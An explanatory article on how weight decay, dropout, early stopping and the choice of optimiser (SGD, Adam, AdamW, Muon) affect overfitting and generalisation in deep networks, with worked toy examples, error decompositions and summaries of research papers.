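# Weight decay, dropout and the optimiser: what prevents overfitting in deep networks

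## Overfitting and the parts of a training run

Overfitting occurs when a statistical model fits its training examples so closely that its predictions on new examples get worse. Deep neural networks are prone to it because they contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, often more than there are training examples. With that many weights, a network can fit the chance details of its training set as well as the underlying pattern. Engineers have two long-standing remedies, weight decay and dropout. They also have to choose an optimiser, the rule that changes the weights during training, and mostly do so for speed.

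### Training loss, test loss and the gap

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a single example. For classifiers and language models that number is usually the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Averaging it over the $N$ training examples gives the training loss,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, h_w(x_i)\big),$$

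where $w$ stands for all the weights, $h_w(x_i)$ is the network's prediction for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss on that one example. The test loss is the same average over held-out examples, which come from the same source but play no part in training. Test loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap.

The figures below are invented. They describe three training runs that use the same network and data set and differ only in length.

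| Run (invented figures) | Passes over the data | Training loss | Test loss | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfits | 2 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| Fits well | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Overfits | 200 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A training loss of 0.02 after 200 passes means that the network gives the right answer a typical probability of about 98% on its training examples. On held-out examples, the typical probability fell from 55% after 20 passes to 39% after 200.

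Here, overfitting means further fitting of the training data that raises the test loss. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the word more broadly, for any large gap between training and test performance. By that definition, the network in the table overfits more after 20 passes than after 2, because the gap is four times as large, even though its test loss is more than a point lower.

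Fitting the training set more closely can make a network perform worse on new data. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to sampling noise, because with limited data many of the complicated relationships a network learns exist in the training set only by chance. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which introduced dropout, starts from the observation that many different settings of the weights can usually fit a small training set almost perfectly. These settings make different predictions on held-out data, and nearly all of them do worse there than on the training set.

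### The choices behind a run

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers by training small language models and image classifiers. Their larger language model illustrates the parts of a training run. The data were 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The architecture, or layout of the network, was an eight-layer transformer with 33.6 million weights. The training objective is the quantity the run minimises, which is the training loss with any penalties or reweighting. Here it was only the loss on predicting the next token. The optimiser was either AdamW, the usual choice, or Muon, introduced in 2024. For regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting, the team used weight decay and no dropout. They fixed the stopping time in advance at 5,000 steps.

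Early stopping ends a training run when the loss on a validation set, checked after each pass, has not improved for a while, rather than on a fixed schedule. The validation set is held-out data reserved for such decisions and separate from the test set. In the invented example, training would end around the 20th pass. According to Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping is crucial when some labels are wrong or inherently uncertain, and makes little difference when the classes are cleanly separable.

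The best values of these settings depend on one another, even though an engineer can change each setting separately. In a tuning search on one image task, Akhtar and colleagues selected a weight decay strength of 0.45 for AdamW and 0.05 for Muon. The search covered 23 candidates with a single random seed, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the result illustrates why a regularisation setting tuned for one optimiser may not suit another.

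### From gradient to weight change

The gradient of the training loss has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. Optimisers differ in what they use in place of $g_t$.

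Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Each step takes far less computation, but the gradient is noisier. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that the variance of the batch gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error.

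Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of current and past gradients, $m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + g_t$, so noise partly cancels and consistent gradients add up. With $\mu = 0.9$, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while one that flips sign at every step shrinks to about half.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $\hat m_t$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v_t$, of the squared gradient, with a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. The step is

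$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take one weight whose gradient stays at 10 and another whose gradient stays at 0.1. SGD moves them by amounts that differ a hundredfold; Adam moves both by about $\eta$. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m_t$ stays near zero and Adam barely moves that weight. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate operation.

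Muon uses the matrix structure of a hidden layer's weights, which Adam ignores. The momentum matrix can be decomposed as $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain paired output and input directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each pair, called its singular value. Muon steps along $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions but sets every strength to roughly one, so that a few dominant directions no longer take up most of the step. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

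Muon's updates take longer to compute than AdamW's. In small-scale tests by Akhtar and colleagues, which used unoptimised code, the optimiser took up 56–70% of training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW. Given equal training time, AdamW did better on language, though Muon still did better on images. Large-scale training uses better code, and the optimiser's share of training time is different. Khona and colleagues report that Adam-style optimisers remain the most common in the pretraining of language models, but Muon is also used in production. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with it, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and better training stability as the reasons. DeepSeek kept AdamW for a few components, such as the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and applied weight decay to the Muon-trained weights as well.

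### Regularisation, explicit and implicit

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, either by adding a penalty on large weights to the objective or by shrinking the weights slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if gradients from the training data keep offsetting this shrinkage. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) analyses why this can reduce overfitting.

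Dropout switches off a new random selection of the network's units for each training example and uses all the units at test time. Hinton and colleagues wanted to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, since such combinations tend to work on the training data and fail on other data.

Both remedies steer training towards some solutions over others, which matters because solutions that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example, $x = (1, 2)$ with target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ gives zero training loss, including $(5, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-3, 4)$. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation. Gradient descent starting from zero can only move the weights along the direction $(1, 2)$, so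 it ends at $(1, 2)$. Adam, from the same start, cancels the difference in gradient size between the two weights, so it moves them by equal amounts and ends at about $(1.67, 1.67)$. On a new input $(1, 0)$, the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the model trained with Adam predicts about 1.67.

Both answers minimised the objective equally well, so the difference comes from the training procedure. Such a preference is called implicit regularisation. Adding a very small penalty on the sum of squared weights gives the objective a single minimum, very close to $(1, 2)$, and either optimiser will converge to it if it runs long enough with a shrinking step. This is explicit regularisation, a preference written into the objective. Which prediction is right depends on facts that the training example does not contain. Krogh and Hertz likewise note that, for linear networks in general,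 the training set has no information for choosing among the solutions that fit it.

Oliveira and Savazzi (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations*, distinguish explicit from implicit regularisation by whether a technique changes the training objective, but the literature is not consistent. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) calls a technique explicit if its sole purpose is to limit the model's capacity, wherever it acts. Dropout has no visible penalty term, but it counts as explicit on either definition because its noise changes the loss that training minimises. AdamW's weight decay acts outside the objective, so it is not explicit on a strict reading of the first definition, though nearly everyone calls it explicit.

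Real networks interpolate too. Dive into Deep Learning notes that deep classifiers can typically fit every example in data sets of millions, and that making such a network even larger often improves its test results. Interpolation is therefore not the same as overfitting. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports an early experiment of this kind on networks trained without weight decay or dropout. Test error kept falling as the network grew past the size it needed for zero training error, even with 5% of the labels randomised. Adding weight decay helped only slightly. The paper suggested that the optimisation itself introduces implicit regularisation. That is now a common belief, but *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings far from what practitioners train.

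### Single-pass and repeated data

The risk of overfitting depends heavily on how often the network sees the same example. In single-pass training it sees each example about once, while in repeated-data training it goes over the same examples in many passes, called epochs. The benchmark of Akhtar and colleagues includes both. Their language runs processed about 20 million of the 100 million available tokens, and their image runs made 100 passes through a training set of at most 45,000 pictures.

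In a single pass over the training data, every batch is new to the network, so the loss on that batch, measured before the weight update, is already an estimate of the test loss. Without repetition, the quirks of particular examples are not reinforced. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) varied the number of passes in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They trained an image classifier for a fixed 5 million iterations on subsets of 10,000 to 5 million pictures, which gave between 500 passes and one. The generalisation gap vanished at the single-pass end. Large language models have mostly been trained with close to one pass, and image classifiers with many.

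### Two senses of generalisation

So far "new examples" has meant new examples from the same source. Krogh and Hertz likewise define generalisation error as an average over the input distribution. Srivastava and colleagues use dropout to keep a network from learning patterns that would be missing from test data "even if it is drawn from the same distribution". Researchers proposed both weight decay and dropout to improve performance on new examples of this kind.

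People also speak of generalisation when the source of the data changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a face recogniser trained on elementary-school pupils and deployed on the general population. Even if its test loss on held-out pupils were excellent, with no gap between training and test loss, it would probably fail on adults. Early stopping would not detect this failure, because the validation set contains only pupils. A remedy for sampling noise may also help here, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

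### The optimiser's part

Optimisers have traditionally been designed for efficiency, while other parts of the training run prevent overfitting in the same-source sense. Kingma and Ba presented Adam as a method for efficient optimisation, and used weight decay and dropout to control overfitting in their experiments. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) advertise over 30% extra sample efficiency on the code page for Muon. But Khona and colleagues list "the generalization ability of the model" among the things an optimiser governs, and the toy model above shows how this could be true.

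Test loss alone does not show whether an optimiser generalises better, because it is the training loss plus the gap between the two. Akhtar and colleagues found a lower test loss with Muon in all 20 of their matched comparisons at equal data, but Muon may have either generalised better or fitted the training data further. Conversely, a new optimiser could reach the third row of the invented table in a tenth of the time. If it lowers the training loss faster and the network then overfits, is that a defect of the optimiser or of the regularisation that was supposed to prevent overfitting?

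## Telling poor optimisation from poor generalisation

A network can have a high test loss because it is too small for its task, because it had too few examples to learn from, or because the optimiser stopped before fully minimising the training loss. Learning theory traditionally covered the tradeoff between the first two causes. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2008) added the third.

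### Three parts of the excess loss

Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new examples, which is what the test loss estimates. Call the best conceivable predictor $f^*$, and the best one that the network could represent with any setting of its weights $f_{\mathcal F}$. Among the settings of the weights, $f_n$ is the one with the lowest training loss on the $n$ available examples, and $\tilde f_n$ is the one the optimiser actually delivers. The excess loss then splits into three parts:

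$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

*A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) defines the three errors as the averages of these differences. All three, including the optimisation error, use the loss on new examples, although the optimiser minimises the training loss.

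The invented runs in the previous section show why that matters. Suppose that no predictor could get below a test loss of 0.30, because some examples are ambiguous, and that the best weights for this network would reach 0.35. Suppose also that the run of 200 passes fully minimised the training loss.

| Run (invented figures) | Test loss | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Total excess |
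|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 20 passes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.30 |
| 200 passes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The optimisation error after 20 passes is negative: the network does better on new examples because it has not yet minimised the training loss. If a faster optimiser brought the same network to the result in the third row, the test loss would rise by 0.35. On this accounting, the optimiser would have worked as intended, and the rise would come from the estimation error of 0.60, which incomplete optimisation had partly offset.

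A better optimiser can change only the optimisation error. A larger network lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error through overfitting, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains, while more data lowers the estimation error but increases the computation needed to minimise the training loss. Weight decay and dropout target the estimation error. Too much of either keeps the network from using its capacity, which in effect raises the approximation error.

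The first two errors tend to trade off against each other. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that this trade-off does not follow from the decomposition, though textbooks often present it as if it did. Some architectures in practical use have so many weights that, according to the trade-off theory, learning should be impossible. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this argument is not a proof, and that such networks need not have a large generalisation gap.

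Bottou and Bousquet's main point was that how precisely to minimise the training loss depends on whether examples or computing time is scarce. When examples are scarce, an engineer can minimise the loss fully and only has to choose the right size of model. When computing time is scarce, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the extra time needed for a more precise minimum must come from using fewer examples or a simpler model. This tradeoff is how SGD can show, in the words of Bottou and Bousquet, "very good generalization performances despite being very poor optimization algorithms".

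### A deeper network that fits worse

We cannot compute these three numbers for a real network, because $f^*$ and $f_{\mathcal F}$ are unknown, but the training error is sometimes enough to identify the problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million photographs. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of validation images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also had higher training error throughout training, so overfitting does not explain its worse validation result, even though it has more weights.

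Lack of capacity cannot explain this either. If the deeper network contained a copy of the shallower one and its extra layers passed their input on unchanged, both networks would have the same training error. So a solution at least that good existed, but SGD did not find it in the time available.

The fix was to make each block of layers output $F(x)+x$ instead of $F(x)$, where $x$ is the block's input. A block can then pass its input on unchanged by driving its weights to zero, whereas plain layers have to learn to copy it. With these shortcuts, which added no weights, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for an 18-layer network with the same change. The optimiser was still SGD with momentum, so a change of architecture alone can fix poor optimisation.

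Later work supports the diagnosis but has not settled the cause. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without shortcuts and by 1.5 with them. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, since the 44-layer plain network would train only at a tenth of the rate used for the others. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the problem to gradients that vanish or explode as they pass through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues had thought vanishing gradients unlikely, because their networks normalised the signals between layers and the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected extremely slow convergence instead.

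### Comparing at equal training loss

A technique that improves the test loss without an obvious effect on fitting is harder to classify. One example is unsupervised pre-training. Around 2006, researchers found that deep networks did better if each layer learned to model unlabelled inputs, for instance by reconstructing corrupted images, before the whole network trained on labels. In one set of runs on handwritten digits, pre-training cut the test error of a network with two hidden layers from 1.77% to 1.37%. It could have done this by helping the optimiser find a lower training loss or by acting as a regulariser.

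Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, trained 400 networks from random weights and 400 from pre-trained weights, and plotted test loss against training loss after every pass. Both groups used the same objective and optimiser. At any given training loss, the pre-trained networks had the lower test loss, so better fitting can't explain the difference. Networks with more than one hidden layer even ended with a higher training loss when pre-trained, as one would expect from a regulariser. Pre-training also hurt networks with small layers, which was another sign of regularisation because these networks had little capacity to spare.

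An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. The top layer was limited to 20 units so that it could not simply memorise the training set, and with early stopping, the pre-trained networks had a lower training error than the randomly initialised ones. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the test without early stopping, the pre-trained networks had a higher training error but still had a lower test error. Early stopping had probably halted the randomly initialised networks before they finished fitting, so the first result reflected the effect of early stopping as well as pre-training.

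The conclusion changed again when there was much more data. An ordinary regulariser should help little on a stream of ten million digits, made by distorting the originals, and the best strength for an L2 penalty was indeed zero. Pre-training still helped, and in a network with one hidden layer it lowered the error on the training examples themselves, which is an optimisation effect. The team's explanation was that early examples move the weights into a region that later training does not leave, so a good starting point still helps however much data follows.

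Layer-by-layer pre-training is now obsolete, and these networks were small, but comparing at matched training loss still works for any two training procedures. The comparison also showed that the same technique can be a regulariser or an optimisation aid, depending on how much data is available.

### Early stopping as a penalty

Early stopping is incomplete optimisation on purpose. For a linear model with squared loss, one can work out exactly what it does. Along each principal direction of the inputs, the training loss is a parabola, $\tfrac{s}{2}(\beta-\hat\beta)^2$ plus a constant. Here $\beta$ is the model's weight in that direction, $\hat\beta$ is the value that fits the training data best, and the curvature $s$ is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero, follows

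$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=s(\hat\beta-\beta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta(t)=\left(1-e^{-st}\right)\hat\beta,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Now train to the end with an L2 penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta^2$ instead. The slope is zero where $s(\beta-\hat\beta)+\lambda\beta=0$, which gives

$$\beta=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat\beta.$$

Both formulas leave directions with large $s$ almost untouched and hold back those with small $s$. They roughly agree when $\lambda=1/t$. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps give $t=10$, which corresponds to a penalty of strength 0.1.

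The benefit arises because the data are noisy. In a direction where the inputs hardly vary, the data barely constrain the weight, so $\hat\beta$ is mostly noise. Take two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, true weights 1 and 0.5, and a noise level (the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples) of 0.01. The expected total squared error of the two weights is:

| Method | Share of $\hat\beta$ fitted, curvature 1 | Share of $\hat\beta$ fitted, curvature 0.01 | Expected squared error |
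|---|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Stopped at $t=10$ | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| L2 penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that with $\lambda=1/t$, the error from early stopping is never more than 1.69 times the error from the penalty. The error has two parts. The part from fitting too little of the signal is never larger with early stopping, because $e^{-x}\le 1/(1+x)$. The part from fitting noise is proportional to the square of the share fitted. Since $1-e^{-x}$ is at most 1.30 times $x/(1+x)$, this part is at most $1.30^2\approx 1.69$ times as large with early stopping.

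The match is close but not exact, because no single $\lambda$ reproduces a stopping time in every direction. Ali and colleagues get an exact match by giving each direction its own penalty strength, $s/(e^{st}-1)$. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends this kind of equivalence to learning rates that change during training, as they do in practice.

All of this depends on using gradient descent. An optimiser that divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature fits every direction at the same rate, so stopping it early shrinks well-determined and noisy weights alike. In the example above, its error at the best stopping time is 0.56, compared with 0.22 for gradient descent. If the signal had been mainly in the low-curvature direction, this optimiser could have had the lower error. Adam and Muon also even out progress between strong and weak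 directions to some extent, so a stopping rule that regularises well with SGD may not do so with them.

### Reused and fresh data

Once a network fits every training example, its training loss is close to zero and its generalisation gap is almost equal to its test loss, so splitting the test loss into these two parts explains nothing. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, therefore proposed comparing two networks with the same architecture, optimiser and number of steps. The first is trained as usual, going over the same data many times (the "Real World"), while the second gets new examples at every step (the "Ideal World"). The first network's test error is then the second's plus the error added by reusing data.

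The CIFAR-10 image data set has only 50,000 training pictures, far too few for the second network. The team therefore generated six million similar pictures with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that had 98.5% accuracy. The ordinary network made 100 passes over 50,000 pictures, while the second network made one pass over five million. Both stopped early if the ordinary network's training error fell to 1%, because after that point the ordinary network hardly changes while the second keeps improving.

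Although the twin trained on 100 times as many different pictures, the two networks performed similarly. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the average probability they gave to wrong answers often differed by no more than 3%. A test with real photographs of dogs and birds, which compared 120 passes over 10,000 pictures with fewer than eight passes over 155,000, gave a similar result. This comparison was only approximate, because the second network also trained on its pictures more than once.

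Some apparent differences in generalisation may therefore be differences in how fast networks learn. A convolutional network with 6.6 million weights and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion both fitted the 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new pictures. It also learned faster from fresh data, by enough to account for the whole difference. Pre-training showed the same pattern. Vision transformers first trained on another image collection generalised better with reused data and learned faster with fresh data, so the two effects that Erhan and colleagues found under different conditions occur together here too.

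A faster optimiser does not always improve the final result. Suppose a new optimiser is twice as fast both on fresh data and on a reused training set, and that reusing data does no harm. The network trained on reused data then fits its training set in half the steps, but reaches the same test error as before. To lower that error, the optimiser has to make more progress on fresh data *relative to* its progress in fitting the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly describe good data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) as slowing the fitting of the training set without much harm to learning from fresh data.

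The finding has limits. Reusing data hurt performance more when there was little data or no augmentation, and it can hurt a lot even in linear regression. More important here, the test *loss* of the two networks diverged drastically, because the ordinary network assigned ever higher probabilities to its predictions, including the wrong ones. If overfitting is defined by test loss, the ordinary network could overfit badly while still classifying nearly as well as the other network.

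With fresh data at every step, better optimisation and better generalisation become the same thing. The current weights $w_t$ do not depend on an example $z$ that the network has never seen, so the average gradient over such examples is exactly the gradient of the expected loss on new data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla \ell(w_t; z)\big]=\nabla R(w_t).$$

In single-pass training, SGD therefore descends on the expected loss itself, using noisy gradients. This is the average loss on new examples from the same source, so an optimiser that reduces it faster also does better on those examples. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the examples, so the gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the gradient of the expected loss. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes the choice under a limited time budget as one between reducing estimation error with new examples and reducing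 optimisation error by revisiting old ones.

### Why fewer steps limit the gap

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, argued that speed can also help when the data repeat. Their argument uses stability. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. A stable procedure cannot have memorised much about any single example, and its expected generalisation gap is at most as large as that change in loss.

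Suppose that the loss on each example is convex, that its gradient never exceeds $L$ in size and changes smoothly, and that the step sizes $\alpha_t$ are not too large. Run SGD on two data sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one of them, and pick the same position in both at each step. Nearly always the two runs see the same example, and for a convex loss such a step cannot move them further apart. With probability $1/n$ they see the example that differs, and the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum_t\alpha_t$. A distance of $d$ between the weights changes the loss by at most $Ld$, so

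$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

With $L=1$, a constant step size of 0.01 and one example per step, the limit is 0.02 after one pass and 2 after a hundred. An L2 penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$. The limit is then $2L^2/(\gamma n)$, however long training lasts.

The direction of the result held in experiments on real networks. In a small CIFAR-10 network trained without weight decay, dropout or augmentation, halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. But the bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, not on the number of steps, so it is the same for an optimiser that takes half as many steps, each twice as long.

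Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which the proof needs step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, much faster than common schedules. The bound must also hold for every possible data set, including one with random labels. Large image classifiers can fit random labels, which makes the generalisation gap as wide as it can be. Any valid bound for that number of steps must allow for such a gap, so it cannot explain why the same network does well when trained for as long on correct labels. Hardt and colleagues also say that their theory offers no guidance on how to build a model that reaches a low training loss quickly. They left open whether momentum, which speeds up training, makes it less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) has since answered that question in favour of momentum.

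### When the objective does not fix the solution

The three-part decomposition assumes that the training loss has a single minimiser, $f_n$. The estimation error then depends on the data and the model, and the optimiser affects only how close training gets to $f_n$. This works well for a linear model with plenty of data or an L2 penalty, because the objective then has a single minimum.

A network that can fit its training set in many ways has no single $f_n$. In the two-weight example of the previous section, gradient descent ended at $(1, 2)$ and Adam at about $(1.67, 1.67)$, both with zero training loss. Suppose that the true weights are $(1, 2)$ and that the inputs are independent with variance 1. Adam's solution then has an expected squared error of 0.56 on new examples. This is optimisation error if $f_n$ is gradient descent's solution, even though Adam minimised the training loss perfectly.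 If $f_n$ is Adam's solution, the same 0.56 is estimation error, and gradient descent has an optimisation error of −0.56. Both calculations are correct, and the training objective does not determine which $f_n$ to use.

The pre-training experiments had already shown this problem in real networks, where different starting points alone led to different test losses at the same training loss. The diagnosis of the 34-layer network still holds, because it relies only on training errors.

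## Weight decay as a penalty, a shrinking step and a constraint

Weight decay can be applied as a penalty on the loss or as a step that shrinks the weights directly. The two are equivalent under plain SGD but not under Adam, and AdamW was developed because of this difference.

Hanson and Pratt (1988), in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, describe both. Their shrinking rule is

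$$w_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,w_t-\eta\,g_t ,$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of its size that a weight loses at each step. With $\delta=0.001$ and no gradient, a weight halves about every 700 steps. They then derived a rule of the same form from a cost on squared weights.

In 1988, Hanson and Pratt disliked uniform decay because it shrinks large, useful weights at the same rate as small ones. They tried penalties that push a hidden unit's weights towards zero mainly while those weights are small. On spoken digits, networks trained with one of these penalties needed fewer hidden units and recognised more new recordings. However, the penalties could also make optimisation harder. On a parity problem (deciding whether the input has an odd number of ones), up to 75% of the runs failed to converge in the time allowed.

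### Why smaller weights should help

Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that large weights make a unit's output change sharply when its input changes a little. Keeping the weights small therefore favours smooth functions.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) gives a different reason. Suppose we encode both the network's weights and its errors, using a code suited to bell-shaped distributions around zero. Up to a constant, the total length is the sum of squared errors divided by $2\sigma_e^2$ plus the sum of squared weights divided by $2\sigma_w^2$, where $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_w$ are the assumed standard deviations of the errors and weights. Minimising this length is the same as training with an L2 penalty. The right penalty strength is the ratio $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_w^2$, so the penalty should be stronger when the data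 are noisier or the weights are expected to be smaller.

Krogh and Hertz arrived at the same ratio by minimising the error on new examples. Their argument fits the linear model of the previous section, where a penalty of strength $\lambda$ holds the weight in a direction of curvature $s$ at a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of its best fit. Let $\beta_*$ be the true weight and $\nu$ the noise level, as before. The expected squared error of the weight is

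$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta_*^2+\nu s}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the error from fitting noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=\nu/\beta_*^2$, which doesn't depend on the curvature. In the earlier example, with a noise level of 0.01 and true weights of 1 and 0.5, the best penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. Using 0.04 for both weights reduces the total expected error from 1.01 for the full fit to 0.21.

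Decay also helps when there is no noise. If the training inputs do not vary in some direction, the data do not affect the weight component in that direction. Decay shrinks this component to zero, whereas it would otherwise keep its random starting value. For networks with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz could extend these results only near a solution and for small errors. However, they found that decay lowered test error in a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words.

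### Penalty: the equivalence for SGD

The L2-penalised objective is $L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, so an SGD step becomes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(g_t+\lambda w_t)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,g_t .$$

This matches the shrinking rule for every $w_t$ exactly when $\delta=\eta\lambda$. Shrinking the weights by a fraction $\delta$ is therefore the same as adding an L2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda=\delta/\eta$. For instance, a learning rate of 0.1 and a shrinkage of 0.00005 per step correspond to a penalty coefficient of 0.0005.

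Because of the division by $\eta$, cutting the learning rate to a tenth without changing $\delta$ makes the implied penalty ten times stronger. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, suggest that this coupling is partly why SGD has a reputation for being sensitive to its settings. In their grid search on CIFAR-10, the best combinations of learning rate and penalty lay along a diagonal, so changing only one of them usually worsened the results.

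With momentum, the penalty and the shrinking step are no longer exactly equivalent. The penalty's gradient enters the running sum and keeps acting for many steps, so with $\mu=0.9$ it eventually removes ten times as much weight as it would in plain SGD. A separate shrinking step is applied outside the sum, so momentum does not amplify it.

### Shrinking step: why Adam is different

Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the objective, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same amount. A weight with a typical gradient of size $s$ then shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/s$ per step instead of $\eta\lambda$.

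Suppose two weights of size 1 have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01. The penalty coefficient is 0.001, so the penalty adds 0.001 to both gradients. The learning rate is also 0.001, and the gradients of the training loss average out to zero, so only decay has a lasting effect.

| Typical gradient | Loss per step, Adam with L2 penalty | Loss per step, AdamW | Lost after 10,000 steps, Adam with L2 penalty | Lost after 10,000 steps, AdamW |
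|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 63% | 1% |

With the penalty, the weight with small gradients shrinks about 100 times faster. If a weight gets no gradient from the data, Adam rescales the penalty's tiny gradient and moves the weight towards zero by about $\eta$ per step, almost regardless of the penalty coefficient.

AdamW keeps the shrinkage out of the division:

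$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The software library PyTorch uses this form. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, the shrinkage follows the learning-rate schedule but does not depend on the base learning rate. They call this decoupled weight decay.

No choice of penalty coefficient makes Adam with L2 behave like AdamW. Suppose an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix $M$ before each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the penalty changes the weights by $-\eta\lambda Mw$, while a step that shrinks them by a fraction $\delta$ changes them by $-\delta w$. These agree for all $w$ only if $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the optimiser must scale every component of the gradient equally, which Adam generally does not.

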